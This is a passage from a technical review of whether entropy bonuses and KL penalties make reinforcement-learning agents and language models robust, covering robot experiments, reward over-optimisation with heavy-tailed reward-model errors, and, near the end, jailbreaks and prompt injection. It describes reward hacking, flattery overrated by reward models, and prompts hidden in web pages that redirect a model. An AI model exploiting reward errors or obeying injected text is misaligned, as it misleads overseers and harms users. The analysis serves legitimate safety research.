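Tessler and colleagues built their two methods on an older algorithm, DDPG, so SAC could have done well for reasons unrelated to entropy. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine widened both methods' networks to 256 units to match SAC's, added a second value network so that training could use the lower of two estimates, and raised the exploration noise from 0.2 to 1.0. These changes brought no significant improvement, except that one method, with wider networks, became the best of all on heavy versions of Hopper. The second value network generally worsened performance, perhaps because the adversary also learned from the lower estimates and became weaker.

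These ablations make the choice of algorithm a less likely explanation but do not rule it out, because none of them trained Tessler and colleagues' adversary against a SAC agent. Comparing SAC at a large temperature with SAC at a very small one gives better evidence, since the rest of the algorithm stays the same. But SAC explores through its policy's randomness, so lowering the temperature also reduces exploration.

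### Several routes to the goal

The barrier experiment from the start of this report most clearly supports the many-routes explanation. Eysenbach and Levine placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal, and ran 100 episodes from the same initial state. Their main text describes the ordinary agent as TD3, a successor to DDPG, but their appendix describes it as SAC with a temperature of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. If the appendix is right, the choice of algorithm cannot explain the difference.

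Another experiment tested whether adding noise to an ordinary agent's actions would work as well as MaxEnt training. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to pass some costly regions early on and then cross open space. The MaxEnt agent acted almost deterministically near the costly regions and more randomly afterwards, so it often got around an L-shaped obstacle that appeared only during testing. The ordinary agent always hit the obstacle when no noise was added. Enough constant noise sometimes got it around the obstacle, but also made it stray into the costly regions.

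In another test, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Agents trained at any of the temperatures did well when the puck was not moved, but only those trained at the highest temperature coped with large displacements. They take this as support for their theory that the temperature sets the size of the robust set. However, no adversary chose the direction, and the puck jumped to a place it could not have reached in one step. Knowing several routes from the original position also helps little once the puck has moved, because the agent has to know what to do from the new position. An agent that acted more randomly in training has probably had more practice in such positions, which explains the result at least as well as their theory does.

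Their peg-insertion test did use an adversary, an evolutionary search algorithm that looked for the hole position that most harmed each trained agent's performance. For small shifts, both agents succeeded almost every time. When the search could move the hole by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt agent still succeeded, and neither agent could manage larger shifts. The MaxEnt agent took many different routes to the hole, while the ordinary agent always took the same one. The search can miss the worst position, so these success rates are upper bounds on the true worst-case rates.

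For a test with a button-pressing robot arm, Eysenbach and Levine's main text describes a button that moved closer or further away. According to the appendix, however, they changed the agent's observations so that the button appeared to be elsewhere. This makes the test an attack on observations, which neither of their theorems covers. The temperature was 10 in this test and 0.01 in the barrier test, so whether a temperature is large depends on the scale of the rewards.

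### One large wall or seven small blocks

Ashlag and colleagues tested whether agents trained with policy entropy learn several routes. They trained agents to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid from the top left to the bottom right, then changed the grid. They compared agents trained with no entropy bonus, with policy entropy, and with both state and policy entropy. In each case they used the highest temperature that lowered performance on the original task by less than 5%, so an agent could not look robust merely because it had learned the original task better. They trained each type of agent with 25 random seeds and ran 200 test episodes per policy.

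| Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven blocks scattered at random | Both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy alone did slightly better |
| One wall, six squares long, in a random column | State entropy did much better than policy entropy alone |
| Goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy helped, and state entropy helped considerably more |

Policy entropy mostly adds small variations around one main route. These can get past a single block, but a long wall can cut off the main route and all its variations. Ashlag and colleagues got the same result in the pushing task when they put a barrier across the best path.

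That result seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's, whose agent often got around a similar barrier with policy entropy alone. One likely reason is the learning algorithm. Ashlag and colleagues used A2C for the grid and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the pushing task. Standard versions of both algorithms reward the entropy of the current action but not the entropy expected later. SAC rewards current and future entropy, so it also rewards the agent for reaching states with several good options. The weak results for policy entropy may therefore not apply to the full MaxEnt objective.

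Another of their experiments separates the effect of random actions from that of varied routes. They took an agent trained with both policy entropy and state entropy, then trained it for 2 million more steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but its state entropy, return and success at getting past obstacles barely changed. The agent evidently needed little randomness at each step, as long as its routes still varied between episodes. This is the best evidence for the many-routes explanation, although it concerns agents trained with state entropy.

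Raising the weight on state entropy improved performance with the barrier up to a point, then made little further difference. The benefit also depended on measuring state entropy over enough episodes at a time. With only four, state entropy was no longer clearly better than policy entropy. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only that task would not notice the problem.

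No proved set includes the walls or blocks. Moving the goal resembles a change in reward, but even the exact theorem for state entropy gives no useful guarantee for it. Suppose that each of the 64 squares is a state and that the agent earns 1 at the end of a 15-step journey. Moving the goal lowers the reward in one square by 1 and raises it in another by 1, which uses a budget of only 0.017 at a temperature of 1. But even if the agent takes direct routes and spreads its visits as evenly as those routes allow, the theorem guarantees only −0.13 per step, which is uninformative because the agent's return can never be negative. Moving the goal also changes the dynamics, because reaching it ends the episode.

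### Noisy observations and smoother networks

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different explanation, that entropy makes the network itself less sensitive to its input. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. These were the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five entropy settings, including zero. They trained the agents on exact observations and tested them on observations with random, normally distributed noise.

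In the Lorenz system, agents trained with more entropy lost less performance to the noise. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, this was true only up to an intermediate entropy setting, after which robustness declined, especially at the highest setting.

The entropy bonus fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so all the agents finished on the ordinary objective. The theorems about maximising the MaxEnt objective therefore do not apply to the final policies. Any lasting benefit must come from what happened early in training, such as wider exploration or reaching a different region of network weights.

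Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that predicted their robustness. They multiplied the norms of each network's layers, which gives an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. As entropy rose, this product fell in the Lorenz system and fell then rose in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, matching the pattern of performance loss in both. This fits the smoother-network explanation, but the product can be far above the network's actual sensitivity. The researchers also did not change the norms separately from the entropy, so the match is only a correlation.

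The other measure, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to small changes in the network's weights. It also tended to be lower for the more robust agents. But for a normally distributed policy with standard deviation σ, this measure is proportional to 1/σ², so doubling σ cuts it to a quarter even if the average action stays the same. A low value may therefore reflect more random actions rather than a smoother network.

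Their measure of robustness can also mislead, because it divides the increase in cost by the cost without noise. If noise raises one agent's cost from 10 to 12 and another's from 20 to 23, the second agent looks more robust because its cost rises by 15% rather than 20%, even though its cost is higher in both conditions and rises by a larger amount.

### Keeping a distance from danger

An agent that always takes its most likely action after training loses the advantage of knowing several routes. Any robustness that remains must come from choosing a better route or responding better to unfamiliar states.

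*Viability of Future Actions* tests this kind of robustness. In its grid world, an agent next to a cliff has three safe moves instead of four. A safe policy there can have an entropy of at most log 3 (1.10 nats), compared with log 4 (1.39 nats) further away. The entropy bonus therefore makes squares near the cliff, and squares that lead to them, slightly less attractive. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves away from the edge and takes longer to reach the goal.

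In the linear control problem, the temperature did not affect the average action because random actions were equally harmful in every state, unlike in a problem with a cliff, where they are more harmful near the edge.

The researchers then trained SAC without noise on two simulated robots and tested it by adding random noise to its most likely action. In Pendulum, the agent earned more by leaning towards 40° but failed if it passed 90°. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs of 100 episodes each. Motor commands range from −2 to 2 in Pendulum and from −1 to 1 in Hopper.

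| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures made the controllers much more robust, though not every increase helped, and the Hopper results varied widely between training runs. Agents trained at higher temperatures also received less reward. The pendulum stood more upright than the task rewarded, and at high temperatures some Hopper agents stood still, which is safe but does not accomplish the task.

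Part of this effect may arise because failure ends the episode, so the agent loses the entropy bonus it would have collected afterwards. The researchers point out that this loss works like an extra penalty for failing, and that it grows with the temperature α. In Pendulum, the bonus is at most α log 4 per step, or about 139α in total at a discount factor of 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the lost bonus could exceed the explicit penalty of 90. Training at a low temperature with a larger penalty might therefore produce some of the same caution. The table also includes no agent trained without the entropy bonus.

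No theorem covers these results, because the noise is random and the tested policies are deterministic. The results still show that an entropy bonus can make an agent's most likely action safer, which the many-routes explanation cannot account for.

### Tasks that need precise actions

The same preference for states with many acceptable actions can lead an agent into failure. For example, once a quadrotor is falling out of control, every action is about equally bad, so the entropy bonus makes the agent overvalue this state.

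Zhang, Chang and Gao trained SAC on their two-state example, described earlier. The exact MaxEnt policy visits both states, but SAC learned to go to the bad one almost every time. Its policy was a single bell-shaped distribution, which could not easily split its probability between the two halves of the action range, so it settled in the middle of the wrong half. Taking the most likely action would not have helped, because that action was also wrong. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good state.

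Zhang, Chang and Gao then compared SAC at a temperature of 0.2 with PPO without entropy on six control tasks, using five random seeds.

| Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|
| Vehicle: follow a curved path at high speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor: follow a path by setting four rotor speeds | PPO |
| Opencat: walk with a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot: swing up and balance a two-part arm | SAC |
| Obstacle2D: reach a goal behind a wall | SAC |
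| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | SAC |

With a simplified model of the quadrotor, SAC quickly learned to fly. With a realistic one it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the failures. To test this, Zhang, Chang and Gao used the data SAC had collected to train an additional value network without the entropy bonus. In one situation, the vehicle was about to leave its path. SAC's own values were highest for an action that took it further off course, while the values without entropy were highest for braking and steering back, as PPO did. They also modified SAC to use the values without entropy whenever the two sets of values differed sharply, which mostly corrected the mistakes in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Tuning the temperature automatically helped in some of the tasks where SAC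 had failed, but SAC still did not beat PPO, probably because the tuning changes the temperature in every state at once.

These tests measure ordinary performance, without adversarial perturbations, so they do not contradict any robustness theorem. They do limit how useful such a theorem is, since a robustness guarantee does not help if the controller cannot fly the quadrotor in normal conditions.

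The tasks where SAC did better support the exploration explanation. In Obstacle2D, moving straight towards the goal earns an immediate reward but leads to the wall. PPO got stuck there, while SAC's more varied actions took it around the wall. An entropy-trained agent may do better in a changed environment simply because it found a better policy in the original one. Ashlag and colleagues' 5% limit reduces this problem, as does the displaced-puck test, where all the agents did well before the puck moved.

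The grid world in *Viability of Future Actions* shows when the entropy bonus leads to safety and when to failure. In one version, an agent that falls off the cliff stays there but still receives the full bonus of α log 4 at every step. At the discount factor of 0.95, this adds up to 27.7α. The researchers found that any fixed penalty for falling eventually becomes too small as the temperature α rises. A designer who wants the bonus to encourage caution has to end the bonus after a failure or raise the penalty along with the temperature.

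### Attacks that raise a controller's entropy

An adversary can also use a controller's randomness against it. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks on agents that learn a model of their surroundings from camera images and plan with it. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks, such as pressing buttons, balancing poles and walking. The adversary knows the whole network and can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

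One of their five attacks uses the image that most increases the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. They reason that even small random errors can build up into missed contacts or unstable movements in tasks that need precision. Eysenbach and Levine's navigation agent acted almost deterministically near costly regions, and this kind of attack would be meant to make it act randomly there.

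The damage depends on whether the agent samples its actions randomly or always takes the average one. In the balancing problem from the section on linear control, random actions at a temperature of 1 add 0.50 to the average cost. An attack that raised the policy entropy by 1 nat, without changing the average action, would multiply the variance by 7.4 and raise the added cost to 3.69. The same attack would not affect a controller that always took its average action. A neural network is harder to protect in this way, because an altered image that raises the entropy will usually shift the average action too. In Dreamer agents, the altered image also changes the internal memory carried forward to later steps.

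The benchmark's other attacks disrupt the action probabilities differently, lower the agent's estimate of future reward, or corrupt its memory or predictions. Attacks on value estimates, memory and predictions could do as much damage as direct attacks on the policy. Attacks early in an episode or on many frames were especially harmful. Simple defences, such as smoothing or compressing the image, recovered little performance once the adversary accounted for them.

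The benchmark does not compare agents trained with more and less entropy, so it cannot show how the bonus affects their robustness. Its attacks alter observations, while the theorems cover changes to rewards and dynamics. The benchmark does show that entropy is not protective in itself, since an adversary can raise it to do harm.

### Which results test a theorem

Only one of these experiments uses an adversary from a set covered by a robustness proof. In it, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four standard robot tasks, then replaced the reward with r − log π, the worst case in their reward theorem at a temperature of 1. They compared SAC with fictitious play and with SVG-0, which trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus. SAC and SVG-0 both earned high ordinary returns, but only SAC had a high worst-case return.

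That theorem equates the worst-case return with the MaxEnt objective, so the experiment measures how well each algorithm maximises the quantity SAC was designed to maximise. It confirms that a neural network can do this well enough to benefit from the theorem, but it provides little evidence about robustness to the reward errors a designer might make. The entropy of a continuous policy also has no lower limit, so SVG-0's worst-case return can fall indefinitely as its actions become more consistent, however well it performs the task.

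The table classifies the main robustness tests.

| Test | How the perturbation was chosen | Inside a proved set | Actions during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine: altered reward | Exact worst case | Yes | Random |
| Eysenbach and Levine: peg insertion | Adversarial search | No | Random |
| Eysenbach and Levine: barrier | Placed by the researchers | No | Random |
| Eysenbach and Levine: displaced puck | Random direction | No | Not specified |
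| Eysenbach and Levine: changed masses | Range of masses | No | Not specified |
| Ashlag and colleagues: walls and blocks | Random on the grid, across the best path in the pushing task | No | Random |
| Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues: noisy observations | Random | No | Random |
| *Viability of Future Actions*: noisy actions | Random | No | Most likely action |

Outside the first row, robustness often accompanies entropy, but the results do not test the theorems. The evidence that entropy itself causes the improvement is strongest where only the temperature changed, as in the displaced-puck and action-noise tests. Even there, a higher temperature changes the agent's exploration, its final policy and possibly the smoothness of its network at once. None of these studies reports testing the same trained agent against the same perturbation, first with actions sampled from its policy and then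 with its most likely actions. That comparison would show how much of the benefit depends on randomness after training.

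## Language models: the penalty for leaving a reference model

Training a language model on human preferences fits the reward theorem better than these robot experiments do. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Its objective usually includes a KL penalty for departing from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the language model might exploit the reward model's errors. Brekelmans and colleagues name learning from human preferences as an application of their theorem.

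The theorem applies to language models if we treat the prompt as the state, the whole response as a single action and the starting model as π0. Trainers usually give the reward at the end of the response and apply the penalty token by token, but the token penalties add up to α log(π/π0) for the whole response, so the objective is the same. Generating a token only adds it to the text, so the dynamics stay fixed, as the theorem requires, unless the model uses outside tools that might change. The theorem covers errors in the reward but not altered prompts.

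### Which overestimates the guarantee covers

Let r be the reward model's score for a response, r̃ its true value to people, and Δr = r − r̃ the overestimate. The theorem's condition is that, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\exp(\Delta r(y)/\alpha)\big]\;\le\;1$$

The trained model's average true reward is then at least its average score minus α times its KL divergence from the starting model. Trainers can estimate the average score and the KL divergence from sampled responses.

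If the average in the condition is above 1, the guarantee falls by a budget ε, which is α times the logarithm of that average. The reward's zero point is partly a convention, because comparing responses gives only differences in reward. A natural choice is to give the score and the true reward the same average under the starting model. The budget is then never negative, and for normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ it equals σ²/(2α). With σ = 1, the budget is 0.5 when the temperature α is 1, and 5 when α is 0.1.

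This inequality holds at every α, including values not used in training, so an engineer can choose the α that gives the best guarantee. With that choice and normal errors, the total deduction is σ√(2 KL), or about 4.5σ for a model whose KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats.

The condition also limits how much the reward model can overrate any one response. A response with starting probability q contributes q exp(Δr/α) to the average, so the limit is α log(1/q). The same limit applies to a group of responses with total probability q if the reward model overrates them all equally.

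| What the reward model overrates | Starting probability | Limit at a temperature of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A one-word answer | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| A flattering style, found in a tenth of responses | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| One 200-token response, averaging 1 nat per token | e⁻²⁰⁰ | 20 |
| A nonsense string of 133 tokens | about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ | 134 |

The allowance for a long response is large because the penalty for always giving that response is equally large. Using the full allowance would require underrating every other response without bound, but for rare text a small budget permits almost all of it. An overestimate 4.6α below the allowance adds only 0.01 to the average, so a budget of about 0.01α is enough.

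The allowance for a common style is much smaller. Each flattering response may be extremely improbable, but the reward model is likely to overrate all of them for the same reason. The penalty offers little protection against this shared error, because the model can become more flattering without producing text that would be unusual for the starting model.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training improves on the starting model. Under the worst-case reward for the optimal policy, every response is equally good, so the starting model does just as well. Under other rewards in the set, the trained policy does worse than the starting model. In the earlier bandit, if the second arm's reward rises to 101, the trained policy averages 28.6, while choosing at random averages 51.5.

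### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The average in the theorem's condition is at least exp(t/α) times that probability, for every t. With a heavy tail, this product grows without limit, so the average is infinite at every temperature. No finite budget then covers the error, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

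Suppose the starting model produces a response whose reward is overestimated by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A new policy raises the probability of overestimates above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds 15 to the average overestimate, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.15 nats. Another policy raises the probability of overestimates above a million to one in 100,000. It also adds 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy that close to the starting model could add more than 0.024.

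Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high score and a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, so the penalised objective has no maximum. If the heavy tail comes from the error rather than the true reward, these policies end up with no more true reward than the starting model. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow.

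One reply is that the scores from real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token strings and found the nonsense string in the table. A model that used this string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting model but would raise its average score by less than 0.03. At any temperature above about 0.002, the penalty would outweigh the gain.

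However, samples of this size are too small to check the theorem's condition at a low temperature. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the temperature is 0.1, the average of exp(Δr/α) comes mostly from errors near 10, which have a probability of about 10⁻²³. A set of 16,000 samples would rarely contain an error much above 4. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely.

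A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its average is always finite, but this helps little if a few responses have enormous errors. Clipping the reward removes the tail but may introduce a new error. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent would receive the same reward for a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell beyond the clipping point.

Light-tailed errors in the reward model limit the damage from weakening the penalty, but they don't guarantee that the true reward rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. They also give a counterexample without independence, in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model makes errors only on responses whose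 true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects responses the reward model has misjudged, and the average true reward approaches 1 (not 0, as the paper states). Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true reward explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimisation, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

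### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty makes it much more expensive to multiply the probability of a rare response. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² under the starting model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that moving away from the starting model can raise the average overestimate by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the starting model. The variance must be finite, but the average of the exponential need not be. In the example with probability 1/t³, σ is 0.87, so any policy that adds 15 to the overestimate has a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. For the two policies described earlier, it is about 100,000 and 100 million, so the policy that looked almost free under KL is the more expensive one here. Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis also covers this penalty, as one member of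 their wider family of divergences.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability above the reference model's under two penalties. If rewards span a range R and the temperature is α, the probability can grow by a factor of about exp(R/α) with a KL penalty and 1 + R/α with a mixture of KL and chi-squared. For a range of 10 and a temperature of 1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. The paper adds the chi-squared term to direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

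Their guarantee is that, with enough comparisons, the trained model is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the starting model covers well. This holds if people's choices follow a standard statistical model, the network can represent the optimal policy, and the rewards implied by the network's probabilities are bounded. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

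Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove something the KL theorem does not provide, a lower bound on improvement over the starting policy. They assume that the score and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero on the starting policy's behaviour. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy, they show that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\text{score gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

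Suppose training raises the score by 0.8 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the reference model. If the correlation between the score and the true reward is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.13, so training may have made the model worse.

In tasks with many steps, the divergence compares how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, so it also reflects which states a policy's actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. The penalty led to higher true rewards than penalties on action probabilities alone, and chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight. Their theory recommends a weight that depends on the correlation, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating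 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also explains. Measuring the correlation requires some access to the true reward.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a related family, the Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalise large probability ratios more. Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and judged it with a stronger reward model. As the trained model moved away from the starting model, its judged quality rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

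They saw the same contrast when a model searched for token strings that fooled an unaltered reward model. Both experiments used another reward model as the judge, so neither measured quality directly. They also used the same penalty weight for every divergence. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better choice of divergence.

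### Correcting the score itself

Any penalty only limits how far the model can follow a wrong score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for improving the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that the KL penalty does not account for where the reward model is reliable, so it keeps the language model unnecessarily close to its starting point.

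*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a range of plausible scores, for example from several reward models. For each response, an adversary can shift probability towards the low scores, with a penalty of α per nat of KL divergence. The resulting cautious score is the soft minimum from risk-sensitive control, taken over plausible scores instead of next states.

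If eight reward models score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, the average score is 1.2. The cautious score is −0.46 at a temperature of 1 and −1.84 at 0.1. Unlike the adversary in the reward theorem, this one can lower a score without raising another.

The adjustment works only if the reward models score the response differently. If they all give flattery the same inflated score, the adjustment does not lower it. The soft minimum also becomes unstable when low scores have a heavy tail, and Hahami and colleagues suggest averaging the worst fraction of scores in that case. They derive the rule in their paper but do not test it.

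### Reasoning training drives entropy down

Training on reasoning tasks usually replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. It also tends to remove most of the model's randomness. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model's average entropy per token started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon approached zero.

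Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues explain why in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rewarding a token that the model already favours makes the model's choices less random, while rewarding an unlikely token makes them more random. Successful responses consist mostly of tokens the model already favours, so the first effect is usually stronger. The researchers also found that rounding probabilities to 16 bits speeds up the decline in entropy, because training then stops raising the probabilities of unlikely tokens too early. The final entropy can therefore depend on software details unrelated to the temperature in the objective.

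Several groups have found ways to keep entropy high, mainly to keep the model exploring. Petrenko and colleagues report that models with more entropy during training tend to be more accurate, and that their methods leave models better able to learn new tasks afterwards. They cite Eysenbach and Levine's work on robustness, but they cite it as a framework for balancing exploration with using what the model has learned.

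In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) discard some successful responses when entropy is too low and some failed ones when it is too high. They got the best results by starting with high entropy and gradually lowering it slightly. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts was 50% higher than with the baseline method. Training also kept improving the model for up to four times as long.

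*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends high entropy early on for exploration, then lower entropy for better performance and more stable outputs. MaxEnt RL, by contrast, rewards randomness in the finished policy, which is the policy the reward theorem describes.

### Entropy per token, per response and per meaning

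These studies mostly report entropy per token, averaged over the response. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies. At an average of 0.25 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has an entropy of 250 nats. If the average falls to 0.01, the total is still 10 nats, the same as a uniform choice among about 22,000 responses. A model with almost no randomness per token can therefore still give many different responses.

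Entropy per meaning treats responses with the same meaning as one response. It can be far lower than entropy per response, because a model may vary only its wording. The table compares two models that write 100-token answers to a yes-or-no question.

| Model | Entropy per token | Entropy per response | Entropy per meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes, in varied wording | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |
| Says yes or no with equal probability, in fixed wording | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

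The first model has 36 times as much entropy per token, but only the second gives more than one answer. An entropy bonus on tokens would favour the first, just as policy entropy in the grid experiments favoured small variations around one route.

The KL penalty applies to whole responses and depends on the starting model as well as on entropy. A model that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats from the starting model, where q is the probability that the starting model gives that response. The divergence is close to zero if the starting model almost always gave that response, and 250 nats for a typical response of 1,000 tokens at the starting entropy above. With a reward between 0 and 1, a deduction for 250 nats makes the guarantee worthless at any temperature above 0.004.

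### Which assumptions current training meets

Training a large network never exactly maximises the objective, but this limitation matters least because the lower bound on the true reward holds for any policy.

The reference policy also often changes during training. Many methods limit each update by comparing the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses. This steadies training but doesn't keep the model near its starting point. Petrenko and colleagues prove that any update within a standard limit of this kind keeps at least 80% of the previous entropy. Over 50 updates, that bound allows entropy to fall to about 1/70,000 of its starting value.

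Training in stages, using each finished model as the next reference, causes a further problem. Suppose a reward model overrates the flattering tenth of responses by 0.23 and otherwise scores all responses equally. At a temperature of 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 53% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the limit on overrating flattery falls from 0.23 to 0.06, so the same reward model is now well outside the robust set.

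Many developers no longer use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two reasoning-training methods from 2025 that omit it. The developers of one method argue that a model should be free to move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. An engineer can still measure the finished model's KL divergence and apply the lower bound, but nothing in the training keeps that divergence small.

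An automatic check that gives 0 or 1 cannot be wrong by more than 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, but it can still accept wrong answers. If it wrongly accepts one in every thousand of the starting model's responses, a model that gives only such responses has a perfect score and a true reward of zero. The KL divergence of that model from the starting model can be as small as log 1,000, which is 6.9 nats, or 0.007 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

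## Language models: hostile prompts and repeated sampling

An attacker usually manipulates a deployed language model through the text it reads. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. Both attacks alter the model's observations, because they change the text it reads but not what people want from it.

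The reward theorem treats a hostile prompt like any other state. If the prompt elicits a harmful answer and the reward model correctly scores it low, the true reward the theorem guarantees for that prompt is also low. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will answer a disguised request the way it answers the same request stated plainly.

A prompt injection can also be described as a change in dynamics, since opening a page leads to different text. If the attacker always replaces the usual page, no finite budget covers the attack, as with a solid barrier. If the attacker succeeds half the time, the KL divergence is log 2, and in a one-step task the argument behind the 2022 theorem guarantees half the nominal return. But that half comes entirely from visits where the page was not replaced. The theorem also requires positive rewards, so leaking a password cannot be scored as worse than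 earning no reward.

### No agreed distance between prompts

The earlier guarantees against false observations need a limit on how much an observation can change, such as a cap on the change to each pixel that keeps a picture looking the same to a person. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a limit does not carry over to text. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the right label changes with the photograph. But a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so an attack counts however much it changes the original prompt.

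*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) keeps the measure of distance abstract. It aims for a policy whose return, under perturbations drawn at random within some radius, falls more than ε below its average with probability at most β. This target suits typing errors and reworded instructions, but an attacker who finds one of the rare perturbations that cause such a drop can use it every time.

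A distance based on meaning would not solve the problem either. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to evade refusals. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45. The total variation distance between the two distributions of answers is therefore at least about 0.45, which is too large for a bound on policy shift to rule out serious harm.

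Certificates for text exist, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its certificates work best when the hostile addition is short. Its certificates do not cover inserted or deleted text, or attacks that use very long prompts.

### Outputs that should never occur

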